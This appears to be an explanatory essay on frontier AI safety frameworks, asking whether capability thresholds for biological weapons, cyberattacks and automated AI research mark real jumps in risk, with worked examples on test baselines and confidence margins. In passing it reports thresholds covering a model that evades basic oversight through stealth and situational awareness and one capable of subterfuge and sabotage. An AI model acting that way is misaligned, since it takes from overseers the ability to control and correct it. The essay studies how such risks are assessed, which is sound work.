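# Critical capability levels and gradual uplift: do AI danger thresholds mark real jumps in risk?

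## What danger thresholds are and what would count as a jump

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has committed to strengthening a model's safeguards. Thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use to match safeguards to the dangerous abilities of their most advanced models. They usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, especially AI research. Under a framework, a model either has reached a threshold or has not. Test results, however, vary by degree. They include the share of questions a model answers correctly, the ratio of people's performance with its help to their performance without it, and the fraction of attempted intrusions that succeed. A success rate of 40 or 60 per cent does not itself show where danger begins, so people have to decide where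 to set the threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical capability, the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this conclusion on expert assessments and on internal evaluations that indicated large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. In both cases, OpenAI was trying to fit graded evidence to a yes-or-no category. It is a separate question whether risk changes sharply at the threshold or changes gradually, with developers choosing where to draw the line.

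### The vocabulary of the frameworks

Google DeepMind calls its most powerful foundation models "frontier models". Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. A model generation is a major release and its close variants, but the term is loose, and developers mostly use it to count steps of progress. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks. Nine of those frameworks included capability thresholds.

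Most frameworks are built around "if-then" commitments, under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and will delay the model if it does not. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example. (Karnofsky helped to develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president.) The "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions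 should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

The example is based on a threat model, which is a specified path from an actor and an AI model to a harm. Here the actor is a novice, the AI model is used as an expert adviser, and the harm is a weapon the novice could not otherwise have made. If the actor were a state laboratory, the same AI model might matter much less, or matter for different reasons.

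Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with some stated baseline. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give two groups of reasonably talented novices the same basic equipment, search engines and textbooks. One group would also get the model, and the experiment would compare how often each group succeeds in making the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with harmless substitutes for the dangerous material. Most evaluations, such as questions about biology, are simpler and cheaper.

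Whether a model reaches a danger threshold depends partly on the baseline it is compared with. According to METR, OpenAI's framework compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares against a world without generative AI. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. With a fixed baseline, small gains from successive models add up to a large one. If developers instead compared each new model with last year's, each might show only a modest gain, and the series might never reach the threshold.

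### Why developers adopted thresholds

The first frameworks date from September 2023, when METR (then ARC Evals) made the case for them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its policy. Anthropic aimed its policy at catastrophic risks, which it defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it.

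METR argued that people who feared imminent catastrophe and people who thought such worries premature could sign the same commitment, because it would bind developers only if dangerous abilities appeared. The commitment would also help developers decide which protections to build first and give everyone practice for later regulation. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and it warned that evaluations might miss early signs of danger or produce constant false alarms.

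When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it recounted that it had hoped the policy would force it to treat safeguards as conditions of a launch and push competitors towards similar standards (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped the thresholds would give the industry and governments points at which to agree that a risk had arrived, before models reached later levels at which no company could provide adequate safeguards alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from a research institute, records that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The analysis also credits such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

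Most of this reasoning works without any jump. Karnofsky argues for preparing early because dangerous abilities could emerge rapidly while protections take a long time to build, and a fast, smooth rise creates that problem as well as a sudden one does. Karnofsky also thought the scheme a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents. The hope for consensus depends more on a jump, because a moment that everyone can recognise is much easier to find if something visibly changes. Anthropic reported that pre-set levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. That is mild evidence against sharp breaks at those levels, though imprecise tests would produce the same ambiguity.

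### Three kinds of jump

Arguments about thresholds tend to run together three separate events.

A **jump in capability** is an abrupt change in what a model can do. Similarly, a child who multiplies by repeated addition learns the written method and within a week can solve three-digit problems that were too hard before. A **jump in score** is an abrupt change in test results. A learner driver who improves a little with every lesson fails the driving test in May and passes in June. A **jump in harm** is an abrupt change in expected damage. A river rising behind a levee by a few centimetres an hour damages nothing until it reaches the top, when the next few centimetres flood the town.

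The best-studied case of a jump in score without a jump in capability comes from the dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring produces many of these leaps.

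Their argument starts with tokens, the words, fragments of words or digits in which a language model writes. It assumes that the model's average error per token (the cross-entropy loss) falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = \exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which rises smoothly towards 1. If a test gives credit only when all $L$ tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent (which is only roughly true), the expected score is $p^L$. For a five-digit answer, models with $p$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 score about 3, 33 and 77 per cent. The same models average 2.5, 1 and 0.25 wrong digits. An ability therefore seems to arrive between the first model and the second when only fully correct answers count, but to improve steadily when wrong digits are counted.

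Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the metric, the leap disappeared. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

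A capability can also jump while the test score changes smoothly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a model of learning in which a network acquires separate skills one at a time, the common ones first. Its total error is roughly the sum of the frequencies of the skills it has not yet learned. Learning a rare skill hardly changes that sum, even if the skill goes from absent to present. When a test mixes easy and hard questions, losses on the easy ones can also cancel gains on the hard ones, so the total stays flat for a while and then suddenly rises. An average score could therefore hide a jump in a dangerous ability, because the one laboratory step that novices fail may be a tiny part of a broad biology test.

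Expected harm can jump without any change in a model's capability. Karnofsky notes that anyone who holds a model's weights may be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer could therefore raise expected harm overnight by publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Conversely, a model could leap to expert level with little effect on expected harm if suppliers tightly restricted DNA synthesis and key precursor materials, because a novice with excellent advice might still be unable to build a weapon.

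A sharp policy response is a fourth event, and it does not prove that any of the other three has happened. Frameworks often include a safety buffer, so protections start when tests suggest that a threshold is near. Developers may also act because they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the test results are not strong evidence that the risk is high. When its models clearly approached a threshold and it could not tell whether they had passed it, the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

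### What would show a real discontinuity

Identifying a jump requires enough earlier measurements to establish the trend it breaks from. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested came in four sizes, with nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a gap that wide makes it impossible to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but continuous rise. Anthropic explicitly defines one threshold as a break in trend. Part of its test for automated AI research is whether progress runs at double the fastest rate the company has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

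The break should then survive a change of metric. Zhao adds that a claimed jump should hold up when researchers separate easy questions from hard ones and vary the prompts, and that they should be able to find an internal mechanism that explains it. Some breaks pass at least the test of metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' scores on two broad exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Performance began to improve once the training error fell below a certain point, and this tipping point remained when they replaced accuracy with two continuous measures. Such a tipping point may be a bend in the curve, where improvement starts, rather than a leap. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. On an addition task, the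 runs fell into clusters of success and failure even under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring could not fully explain the clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same time.

The dispute therefore remains unresolved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody yet knows in general which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism. These results establish that real breaks can happen. But they come largely from small models, narrow tasks or changes during a single training run, and are far from showing that a threshold for bioweapons or cyberattacks marks such a break.

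It is also unclear which metric should determine whether an ability has jumped. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, discusses whether an ability that jumps on a binary measure but improves smoothly on a finer one should still count as emergent. For a dangerous ability, the answer should depend on the threat model. If an attack fails whenever any one step fails, all-or-nothing scoring may reflect the threat better than a count of partial successes.

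A change in how harm comes about should count as evidence of a jump, even where every test score rises smoothly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, distinguishes a High capability threshold, for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from a Critical threshold, for models that could open unprecedented ones. If a model makes skilled intruders somewhat faster, the number of skilled intruders still limits the damage. A system that runs whole operations without any skilled person removes that limit. To count as a discontinuity, though, the removal has to show up in evidence about what models and their users can do, not just in the definition of a threshold.

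### What would show a chosen line

A steady trend across a threshold is the clearest sign that people chose the threshold and that it doesn't mark a real jump. Models just below it then differ from models just above it by no more than any other neighbouring pair. Because an average can hide a jump, the trend should hold on several tests, and on the hard items separately, before anyone relies on it.

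Another sign is that the threshold moves when someone changes a cost or a phrase. If Karnofsky's 10 per cent were halved, or the $50,000 doubled, an earlier model would reach the threshold. Under another part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, a model counts if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A fall in the price of computing could therefore make a model meet that threshold with no change in its abilities. According to METR's comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not reached, so part of the scale is set relative to the model's current level.

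Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The company was explaining why it had stopped promising to define tests for each next level in advance. Its remark is about how thresholds in different domains line up with one another, and leaves open whether any single threshold marks a jump in risk. A threshold can also fall between a jump and a gradual rise, if a developer sets it where risk climbs so steeply that one model generation makes most of the difference.

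## How developers define the biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds

Developers define most of their thresholds by what someone could do with a model, or by what a model could do alone. Few definitions contain a number, so readers have to interpret them before deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was updated to version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect that July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI has kept using the old thresholds since then. In September, its *Path to Astra* named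 Astra as the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still lists tests under the headings High and Critical.

### From threat model to threshold

Google's staff gather possible risks from their own research, in-house experts and outside studies, then select the domains where serious harm seems most likely. They have chosen four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). In each domain they write scenarios and trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. Google defines the Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along those paths.

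Even along the same path, the minimal set of stages a model must help with depends on what the attacker can already do. For its own tests, OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release. Suppose a novice can manage the first two stages and a trained microbiologist the first three. The novice needs help with three stages and the microbiologist with two. The developer therefore has to decide which attacker it is worried about before it can define the threshold.

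This reasoning gives some grounds for expecting a real jump in risk. If an attack needs all five stages and a novice lacks three, a model that supplies two of them still leaves the novice unable to carry it out, and a model that supplies all three makes the attack possible. But attackers differ in skill, and some can recruit a person for the stage they lack. Each improvement in the model therefore enables a few more people, so risk across all attackers rises gradually even if each attacker goes from unable to able in a single step.

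Google does not publish the list of capabilities that this method should produce. Its biological CCL refers to uplift in "reference scenarios", which the framework does not describe, and to the resulting harm. One argument for withholding the list is that it would help novices by showing exactly which steps stop them. But without it, outsiders cannot check whether the set of capabilities is minimal or whether a given model has it.

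OpenAI sets thresholds only where a risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible causal path to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something that people could not cause without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. Persuasion does not, and OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on a separate research list, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. Google has thresholds that cover all of these domains. Whether a domain has a threshold therefore depends partly on what a developer can test, and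 being able to test a capability does not show whether risk in that domain jumps.

Anthropic lists four thresholds in its policy: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyber, so an Anthropic model that matched Astra's cyber abilities would not reach a threshold because of those abilities alone. Anthropic reserves the policy for the gravest dangers, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with other harms elsewhere. That may be why it has no cyber threshold, though Anthropic gives no reason in the policy.

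In April 2026 Google also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. The TCL for biological and similar weapons differs from the CCL only in the scale of harm, with the same actors, kind of uplift and scenarios. The other TCL concerns a model's ability to discover details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so whether a model reaches it depends partly on the limits of Google's evidence. A model at a CCL needs a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that Google has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. At a TCL, Google assesses the remaining risk but does not require a safety case.

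### The current wording

| Domain | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (with chemistry; at Google also radiological and nuclear) | CCL: gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, adding expected harm "at severe scale". TCL: the same uplift, with a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new one without human intervention. | Known weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Novel weapons: can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier.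 |
| Cyber | CCL: gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. | High: removes existing bottlenecks to scaling operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: with no human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or invents and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal. | No threshold. |
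| AI research and autonomy | Acceleration CCL: people have used it to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Automation CCL: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. TCL: has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. | Automated research: could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Misalignment: has enough access, autonomy and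 capacity for subterfuge that sabotage leading to catastrophe is plausible. |

Google also has an exploratory CCL for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result.

### Actor, task, help and severity

A complete threshold would specify who is acting, what they are trying to do, how much the model helps relative to a stated baseline, and how bad the result would be. Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons came close, since it gave the novice's education, budget, deadline and chance of success. None of the three developers' biological thresholds is as specific.

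The developers also define the actor differently. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic technical background relevant to the task. Google describes its actors by their resources rather than their training, so its wording could cover an expert with little money as well as a beginner.

The thresholds also cover different tasks. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help in creating a known threat, while Anthropic's covers both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it. On a literal reading, a model that helps people make an agent but not release it effectively would reach High at OpenAI but fall short of Anthropic's threshold. However, OpenAI's tests also cover release, so its evaluators may have the whole process in mind.

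The biological definitions use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" to describe how much help a model gives. Developers use numbers mainly in the AI research thresholds, where they can compare a model with their own staff and past progress.

OpenAI gives figures for deaths and damage to define severity, while Google gives no figure for either "severe" or "significant". Anthropic gives a comparison only for novel weapons, whose consequences must be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers harm on a similar scale. Its example is a new agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control, which OpenAI says could kill millions.

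The cyber definitions have fewer parts. OpenAI's describe what the model does but not who is using it. Google's cyber CCL is even shorter, since it specifies neither an attacker nor a target and depends almost entirely on the scale of the harm.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold is unusual because it depends on how the company uses a system as well as on what the system can do. A system meets it only if the company also relies heavily on that system and gives it extensive access to sensitive assets. If one copy of a model answers questions in a chat window while an identical copy helps to train its successor, only the second would be near the threshold. Granting a system new permissions could therefore move it across the threshold without any change to the model.

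### What the model is compared with

Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, which is close to Google's because the chatbots of 2021 were weak. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is 2023, when the best models could already explain a fair amount of science. Anthropic states no baseline for known weapons.

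Suppose that 2 in 100 attackers would succeed with the tools of 2021, 4 in 100 with the best models of 2023, and 10 in 100 with a new model. The new model multiplies the success rate by 5 compared with 2021, but only by 2.5 compared with 2023. A developer that regarded a threefold increase as significant would therefore place the model above the threshold if it used the 2021 baseline and below it if it used the 2023 one. For novel weapons, the two baselines are probably closer together than in this example, because a 2023 model was a poor substitute for a world-leading specialist.

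Thresholds for AI research need a different kind of baseline because they compare progress with the developer's own pace. OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic uses the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. Google refers to "historical rates" but gives no dates. If its staff began to include recent years of AI-assisted work in those rates, the same speed of progress would look less exceptional, and reaching the threshold would require faster progress.

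A new model can be far above a fixed baseline and still add little danger if other companies have already released equally capable models. Google and OpenAI keep the threshold fixed and account for this when they choose safeguards. When judging whether a release is acceptable, Google may consider whether a rival's public model has reached the same level with weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in that situation, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

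### One model, two readings

Larch is an invented model whose test results nobody disputes. In a trial with a harmless substitute for a pathogen, 18 per cent of science graduates complete the laboratory work with Larch, compared with 9 per cent using the tools of 2021. Without human help, Larch writes working exploits for previously unknown flaws, ranging from minor to severe, in nine of forty hardened critical systems. Analysts estimate that its release would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 20,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Two careful readers, Rosa and Tom, accept this estimate as well as the test results.

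Rosa thinks Larch does "significantly help" people make a weapon, because it doubles their chance of success. Tom points out that more than four in five still fail, and that the trial stopped before testing whether the weapon would work outside a laboratory.

They also disagree about what "many" means in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Rosa reads it as a count, and nine critical systems, each perhaps used by thousands of organisations, seem like plenty to her. Tom reads it as a proportion, and Larch failed against more than three-quarters of its targets.

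Tom and Rosa disagree about what "severe" describes in Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale." Larch raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000, and an attack would kill 20,000 people, so it adds $0.001 \times 20{,}000 = 20$ expected deaths a year. Tom applies "severe" to the expected harm, and 20 deaths are far below OpenAI's figure of thousands. Rosa applies it to the attack, which would be severe if it happened, and notes that Larch has doubled its probability. Google's wording allows both readings, and Google publishes no figure for "severe" that would settle the question.

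Rosa and Tom already agree on the results, so more testing would not settle their disagreement. They would have little left to argue about on the first two points if Larch had raised the graduates' success rate from 9 to 90 per cent and broken into 38 of the 40 systems. Vague wording does little harm if capability jumps, because a model then goes from clearly below a threshold to clearly above it. But if capability rises in small steps, some model will eventually fall in the range where careful people disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

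OpenAI rated the models it released in November High for biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the models, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that they deserved a Critical rating but was not confident that they didn't.

OpenAI's restatement of its cyber threshold also shows how small changes in wording can affect which models meet it. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention". When OpenAI explained in September that Astra had reached Critical, it described a model that works across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person's help twice in an afternoon fits the second description but not the first, though OpenAI may have meant only to put the rule in plain language. The restatement also drops the requirement that the flaws be "of all severity levels".

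### Thresholds of kind and thresholds of amount

Some thresholds depend on how much a model increases something, such as the number of successful attackers or the speed of research. Others depend on whether it removes the need for something, such as a human operator or a rare expert. The second kind is more likely to mark a real jump in risk.

OpenAI uses its High level for increases in existing risks and its Critical level for new kinds of threat. Its detailed definitions only partly follow this distinction, though the biology ones mostly do. High covers helping novices create known biological threats, while a model can reach Critical by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a threat without human involvement. A model can also reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a new threat, which is harder to classify. The weapon would be new, but an expert would still be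 involved, and "enable" could mean anything from providing a decisive idea to saving a modest amount of time.

The scheme fits cyber less well. A model can reach High by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, which already removes the human operator. To reach Critical, it must attack harder targets, either by exploiting flaws in many of them or by inventing new strategies. Inventing a strategy may be a change in kind, but attacking harder targets or more of them is a change in degree.

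Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the clearest case of a change in kind. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which today would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Once a model can do that specialist's work, the shortage of specialists no longer limits how many such teams can succeed. Anthropic defines its threshold for known weapons only by an amount, and Google does the same in its CCLs for biology and cyber. Google's TCL and CCL for biology differ only in the scale of harm, so their wording doesn't suggest a natural boundary between them.

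All three developers include some form of full automation, which is a change in kind, among their AI research thresholds. They also set thresholds based on degree, such as OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which is equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant. Of two models that OpenAI released together in November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High and GPT-6.2 Sol did not, according to the company's assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz. Google treats full automation as the more dangerous of its two research CCLs. It recommends stronger protection of model weights for full automation than for accelerated research or any of its misuse thresholds, because an actor with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond those in Google's other CCLs.

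A model can approach a change in kind gradually. For example, a criminal group with 2,000 working hours a year can run 20 cyber operations if each takes 100 hours of human attention, 200 if each takes 10 hours, and 2,000 if each takes one. At zero hours, the group is limited by its computing budget or the supply of targets instead of staff time. The model may improve as steadily over the last hour as over the first 99, but each hour saved allows more additional operations than the one before. A threshold at zero hours therefore marks the end of a steep rise in the number of possible operations, but not necessarily a leap in the model's ability.

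The definitions also don't specify how reliable the model has to be. If Larch completes one operation in fifty without help, one person could say that it can act without human intervention, while another could reasonably require it to succeed most of the time. So a threshold that sounds like a yes-or-no matter can depend on a success rate that someone has to choose.

Developers can avoid part of this difficulty for AI research by looking at results. A model reaches Google's acceleration CCL only when people have used it to make AI development substantially faster. Google can rely on its own experience because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It cannot assume the same about weapons, where an attacker may try much harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model.

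A threshold based on results does not need a laboratory test to stand in for real use, but it provides a late warning and depends on what the company does with the model. A model that could double the pace of research would not reach Google's acceleration CCL while it was unused. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met by either a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI treats as a leading indicator, or the fivefold speed-up, which it treats as a lagging one. Anthropic counts expected as well as observed acceleration, which makes the warning earlier but dependent on a forecast.

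## How test results become a decision that a threshold is reached

A developer has to decide from tests whether a model has reached a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, rather than wait to see what people do with it. It usually begins with the tests that are cheapest to run.

### From quick tests to a decision

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had examined thoroughly, which it checked with automated tests. A model qualified if its gains matched what four times as much "effective compute" would bring, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing. It also qualified if six months of new techniques for getting more out of models had accumulated. Google normally makes a full assessment before the first outside release of each new frontier model, and another for a later version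 if that version seems capable enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

A full assessment depends on elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Testers give the model tools, train it further, refine their instructions and allow it more computing time. They also test versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, because an attacker might steal the weights or find a way around the refusals. Experts then look for what the automated tests miss, a stage OpenAI calls a "deep dive". It can include laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

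Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. The gap between them, called the safety buffer, should be wide enough that a model cannot go from below the alert threshold to the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff judge how close the CCL is, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on stronger safeguards. But if the staff find that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert threshold instead. Resetting it is sensible when a test turns out to be easier than its designers thought. Because Google has this option, reaching an alert threshold requires it to investigate but not to adopt any particular safeguard.

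At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The panel recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, if necessary without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". All three companies therefore decide for themselves whether a model they want to release has reached a threshold.

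### Why a score is not a threshold

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model scoring below them has reached neither level. If a model scores above them, the group may still ask for more evidence, because OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" of everything it knows, including how sound the tests are.

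Deciding that a threshold is reached takes judgment because each test measures a stand-in for the dangerous ability. Evaluators test whether the model can correct a faulty laboratory protocol, explain what practitioners usually learn by experience, or find a fact buried in an obscure publication. These tests can give conflicting results. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, the system scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models at correcting protocols, but still below experts with doctorates. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, though even a much older model had already beaten the average human score on that test.

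No formula combines such results into one number, because how much each result matters depends on which steps an attacker can complete without the model.

The margins of error can also be too small. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company calculates them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at the same questions. This accounts for chance differences between attempts but not for which questions happen to be in the test, so the result of a small test can look more precise than it is. Even a perfect margin of error would apply only to the score, not to how much a model with that score would help a real attacker.

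### Ruling out and confirming

To rule out a threshold, a developer has to show that people with realistic resources could not get enough help from the model. Sometimes an easy test that the model fails is enough, because a model that cannot explain a standard laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through a harder one. If the model passes, the developer learns much less, since explaining a procedure is only part of helping someone carry it out.

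Anthropic's 2025 policy applied this reasoning to AI research. The company considered both of its research thresholds ruled out if a model could not complete a wide range of programming tasks that take people two to eight hours. Otherwise, it would begin testing for the thresholds themselves. As models improve and pass more of these easy tests, a developer can lose the ability to rule out a threshold long before it has good evidence that a model has reached it.

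If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, its policy required it to "act as though" the model had passed it. Anthropic then had to strengthen the safeguards and check that the model was well below the next threshold up. It therefore had to rule out the higher threshold using the same body of evidence that had failed to rule out the lower one.

The case for adding safeguards before a model is proven dangerous comes from comparing two possible mistakes, adding them to a safe model and leaving them off a dangerous one. Suppose safeguards cost $c$, a dangerous model without them would do harm worth $h$, and the chance that the model is dangerous is $p$. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever $ph > c$. When the harm is 20 times the cost, that is true once $p$ exceeds 5 per cent. A developer that waited for proof of danger would be requiring a probability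 much closer to 100 per cent.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer measures a dangerous ability on a single scale, with the threshold at 100. Its tests have a standard error of 10 points, and it expects models to gain 8 points before the next assessment. It wants 95 per cent confidence in any conclusion, which requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or about 16.5 points, for a one-sided test.

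To rule the threshold out, the developer needs the model's score $x$ to stay below 100 even after it adds the expected gain and the margin of error:

$$x + 8 + 16.45 < 100, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 75.55.$$

Ruling out therefore fails above about 75.6. To confirm that a model has already reached the threshold, the developer needs the score to stay above 100 after it subtracts the margin:

$$x - 16.45 > 100, \quad \text{so} \quad x > 116.45.$$

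Confirmation starts at about 116.5. Between the two lie 41 points, which models gaining 8 points per interval take about five intervals to cross.

Let successive models have abilities of 62, 70, 78, 86, 94, 102, 110 and 118, and assume for simplicity that each model's score equals its ability. The developer rules out the threshold for the models at 62 and 70. It can't do so for the model at 78, so it announces that it is treating that model as dangerous and strengthens the safeguards. The first model past the threshold comes three releases later, at 102, but the developer can't confirm that any model has passed it until the one at 118. People outside the company see two ordinary releases followed by an alarming one, although ability rose by the same amount each time.

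The date of the announcement depends heavily on how good the tests are:

| Standard error | Ruling out fails above | First model to get stronger safeguards | Confirmation starts at | First confirmed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.8 | 86 | 108.2 | 110 |
| 10 | 75.6 | 78 | 116.5 | 118 |
| 20 | 59.1 | 62 | 132.9 | 134 |

With worse tests, the announcement comes earlier and confirmation comes later. If the standard error is 20, they are nine intervals apart. A standard error that large is plausible because it should include doubt about what a score means for a real attacker. If that doubt has a standard error of 17 and test noise has one of 10, the combined standard error is about 20.

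Requiring more confidence also brings the announcement forward. With the original standard error of 10 but a requirement of 99 per cent confidence, the threshold cannot be ruled out for scores above 68.7, so the announcement comes when the model is at 70. Chance variation in scores can also shift the date. Under the original cutoff of 75.6, the model at 70 has a 29 per cent chance of scoring high enough to trigger the announcement one interval early, and the model at 78 has a 40 per cent chance of scoring too low to trigger it.

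### When tests understate a model

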